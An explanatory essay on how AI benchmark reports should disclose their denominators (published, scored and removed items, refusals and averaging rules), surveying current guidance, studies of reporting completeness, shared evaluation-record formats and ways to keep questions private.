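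## What a report must state for its denominator to be checked

Outsiders resort to divisibility tests and worst-case ranges because evaluators don't report facts they already have. Most of these facts are simple counts that fit in a short table next to the score.

### The minimum disclosure

| What to state | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, with a hash of the file | confirm that they have the same questions and answer key |
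| Number of items published and number scored | calculate coverage and the range of possible full scores |
| Published, scored and correct items in each category | notice a missing category, or recompute the score with other weights |
| Identifier of each removed item, the reason, and whether the decision came before the results | put items back, and look for removals that favour one model |
| Number of errors, refusals and unreadable responses, and how each one counts | recompute the score under another rule |
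| Averaging rule, including how repeated attempts combine | reproduce the headline score |
| Score under at least one other defensible treatment | see how much the evaluator's choices matter |

Some evaluators already publish some of this information. The OpenTWBench team released its list of withdrawn questions, and Yang and colleagues report each model's coverage on MuLA-Bench.

The invented benchmark of 1,000 questions about company documents, with its reported score of 75.6%, shows what a complete entry looks like. A leaderboard needs only one line:

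> **75.6%** (620 of 820 scored items; 1,000 published. Left out: 100 unanswerable questions and 80 ungraded comparison questions. 68.9% if ungraded items count as wrong.)

The rest can go in an appendix or a results file:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | version 1.2, SHA-256 beginning 7c41e9 |
| Items | 1,000 published, 900 run, 820 scored |
| Correct / scored / published | lookup 320 / 400 / 400; calculation 210 / 300 / 300; comparison 90 / 120 / 200; unanswerable 0 / 0 / 100 |
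| Removed before the run | 100 unanswerable questions, skipped by a category filter set in advance; identifiers in `removed.csv` |
| No verdict | 80 comparison questions with unreadable grader verdicts, left out; identifiers in `unscored.csv` |
| Errors and refusals | no errors; 12 refusals, counted as wrong |
| Average | equal weight for every scored item, one attempt each |
| Other treatments | 68.9% with the 80 ungraded items counted as wrong; 62.0% to 80.0% on all 1,000 items |

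The last entry gives a range for the full benchmark because nobody ran the unanswerable questions.

Readers need more than counts to recompute a score. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) examines whether outsiders can recompute claims based on Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks for the Inspect harness. For one test of AI agents, outsiders lack the list of tasks that remained after filters for graphics hardware, vision and downloads. They also lack the results for individual questions, so they can't work out what the agents would have scored with partial credit.

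The second score takes almost no extra work to produce, because changing how missing verdicts count requires only arithmetic on results the evaluator already has. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* recommends that benchmark papers ideally report a range of scores across reasonable variations in the test procedure. Some variations require new runs, such as changing the prompt, which moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points in the paper's experiments, or removing tools, which cut the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on one engineering benchmark from 74% to 38%.

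An evaluator could still choose an alternative treatment of unscored responses that happens to make no difference to the score. It is safer to name the alternative before the run, or to change the treatment of the largest group of unscored responses.

### What current guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers part of this list in its guidance on automated evaluation. It asks evaluators to label each version of an evaluation, explain how they divided up the items, and state how they combine repeated attempts into a score. It also asks them to keep full logs, along with the code version and settings, but evaluators can keep logs without publishing them.

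The Network does not ask evaluators to report how many items they excluded, or whether errors and refusals stay in the denominator. The closest it comes is asking them to define the scope of the measurement and acknowledge "any excluded aspects", which refers to aspects of the ability being tested. An evaluator could satisfy this by noting that a LoCoMo score does not cover refusal, without mentioning that 446 questions are missing.

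The gap matters more because the Network advises reporting final results on only 20–30% of the items. On a 1,000-item benchmark, that could leave 200 items. Losing 20 of them to errors would lower coverage of the test portion to 90%, and the guidance does not require anyone to report that.

The Network's glossary also describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice. If evaluators preregistered their rules for removing items, readers could tell which removals the evaluators had planned before seeing the results.

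On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its voluntary guidance AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31, including on important practices missing from the draft. The draft's third part covers the analysis and reporting of results, where a rule on item counts would belong. NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. A disclosed item count describes the first, but readers can infer little from it about the second unless the items represent the wider pool.

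Other documents have broader or different aims. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government's ISED, sets out disclosure principles for evaluations of all kinds. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers draft templates. For tests of agents, the Network refers evaluators to the paper by Zhu and colleagues that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

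In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compare 15 existing standards, formats and tools. They judge that none fully covers what a reporting framework needs, and that eight, including the STREAM reporting standard, cover only part of it. This is not a neutral assessment, because they were arguing for their own format.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page describes a reliability score for benchmarks, rather than individual evaluations, based on 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 ways to reduce those risks. The 26 results listed there run from 0.115 to 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score could show that a benchmark is well made, but not which of its items a particular evaluator counted. The page lists results under codes, so readers can't look up a benchmark by name.

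### How complete published results are

Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one field needed to repeat the evaluation. *What a benchmark score actually measures*, a blog post from LayerLens, a company with its own evaluation platform, wrongly gives the 96.5% as a share of the 101,955 results instead of the 50,461 combinations.

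Reuel and colleagues did not check for item counts. For most benchmarks, they checked only two fields, temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) and maximum response length. The length limit is missing from 95.6% of the combinations, so it accounts for nearly the whole finding. For tests of agents, they also checked other fields, including the evaluation's plan and limits, both of which are always missing.

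A report could therefore pass this check without giving any item counts, or fail it despite documenting every removed question. The finding shows that reports often omit details, but it doesn't measure how many fail to disclose their denominators. It may also overstate the gaps, because some records come from leaderboards, and the collection may lack settings described only in a linked paper.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outside evaluators filled in 16.6% on average. The benchmarks themselves are also poorly documented. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the information in a 28-field checklist, equivalent to three fields.

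Batzner and colleagues come closer to measuring whether evaluators report item counts. Their collection of results has a field for the number of samples behind a score, which is filled in 30% of the time on average across 31 source formats. This macro average weights each format equally, so the share of all results with a sample count could be very different. For example, the field for the service that ran the model has a macro average of 27%, but only about 2% of all results have it filled in.

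Even a completed field gives readers only one of the two numbers they need, since it omits how many items the benchmark published. LayerLens recommends recording eleven values with every score, including which tasks the evaluator selected, but not the number of tasks that failed to get a verdict.

Missing counts also make disagreements between scores harder to resolve. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 181 groups of results contain scores from more than one organisation for the same model and metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differ by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Prompts, model settings and chance are possible causes. So are differences in the items scored, which a reader could confirm or rule out with item lists.

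### Shared formats for evaluation records

Every Eval Ever, the format from Batzner and colleagues, can hold item-level results but does not require them. Each evaluation has a summary file and, optionally, a second file with one line per item, which includes the response, the score and a field for errors such as refusals and timeouts. The summary can record the second file's length and checksum, so a reader can tell if someone has shortened or changed it.

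These checks start from the logged items, so they can't reveal earlier omissions. When the software converts results from the HELM harness, it takes the item count and identifiers from the requests sent to the model. In the company-documents example, it would record 900 items and nothing about the 100 questions the filter removed.

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. Their software records an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. This is a reasonable compromise for a collection of past results, but people running a new evaluation have less excuse for leaving out its item-level file.

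The format also doesn't distinguish an average over several benchmarks from a score on one of them. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of open comments on the format, one contributor reports having to guess which entries are averages. Another contributor points to a multilingual test where the entries for each language look just like the entry for the average across languages. Anyone who averaged all the entries would count each language twice.

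Reuel and colleagues deal with this by giving each score a path of up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a metric. In their example, GPT-5 is said to score 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The path shows that the score covers only the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, a version of the benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis, but readers still need the item count.

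Shared records can also preserve corrections. Batzner and colleagues propose that nobody should edit a published record. A corrected result would get a new record linked to the old one, and a withdrawn result would stay in the collection with a short reason. If an evaluator changed a list of removed items, readers could compare the scores from before and after the change.

### Private questions, large logs and extra numbers

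The most serious objection to full disclosure is that developers can train a model on published questions and answers, and its score may then reflect memory instead of ability. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. They cite the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose active questions are secret but whose specifications are public, as are studies of how well scores predict college grades.

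They class the averaging procedure as private, along with the questions and answer key. The risk of memorisation does not justify this, because nobody can learn an answer from an averaging rule.

A better argument for hiding the weights is that a developer who knows that refusal questions don't count has little reason to improve on them. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which uncertainty about the weights makes people spread their effort across several goals. But the weights only need to be secret before the evaluation. A benchmark operator could announce several possible weightings in advance and publish the chosen one with the results.

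For the questions themselves, evaluators can publish substitutes:

| Published instead of the questions | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for each category | coverage, averages and possible full scores | which items are missing within a category, and why |
| A protected hash for each item | whether two evaluations used the same items | whether a removed item was really faulty |
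| An outside auditor's findings | whether the auditor confirms the counts and reasons | the auditor's competence and independence |

Ordinary hashes can reveal the answers. Every Eval Ever computes an item's hash from the question and reference answer together. Someone may already have a four-option question, perhaps because their company hosted the model and logged its input. They can then find the answer in at most four attempts by hashing the question with each option and comparing the result with the published hash.

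Adding a long secret string to each item before hashing prevents this. The benchmark's operator can use the same strings in every evaluation so that the hashes stay comparable, and can give the strings to an auditor who needs to verify the items. Publishing a hash of the complete list of items before the run would also let the auditor confirm that nobody changed the list after seeing the results.

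An outside body can also run the test. NIST has done this for face recognition, using the same hidden data for every company and publishing detailed results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a new NIST programme tests AI models on unseen data, starting with models that process both images and text. Outside testing removes the developer's control over the item list, but outsiders still need NIST's counts to know what each score covers.

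Readers can check a denominator without complete transcripts, so the size of full logs is a weaker objection to publishing item-level results. A row with an item's identifier, category, status and score takes about 100 bytes. *What Does an Evaluation License?* says MMIU, a test of models that process images, has 11,698 questions and a dataset of about 25.5 gigabytes. The evaluation's files include no responses that readers could use to compare systems. A status table for all the questions would take about one megabyte per model, and would let readers compare an average over questions with one that weights the 52 tasks equally.

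Rerunning the model is a poor substitute for keeping these records, even when it is cheap, because a new run produces new responses and can't establish how the evaluator counted the old ones. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating a simple 1,000-question evaluation costs between 2 cents and $1.60, depending on the model and grading. Tests of agents can cost far more, and one run in their records cost $412.

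Extra scores make a leaderboard harder to read. Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who use evaluation results, and those working in policy wanted clear conclusions they could absorb quickly. The team therefore offers a plain-language summary and a detailed research view of the same record. A leaderboard could keep one headline score and put the category counts and alternative scores in a second view. The fraction and the published item count should stay next to the headline score, because people who copy that score elsewhere are unlikely to open the second view.
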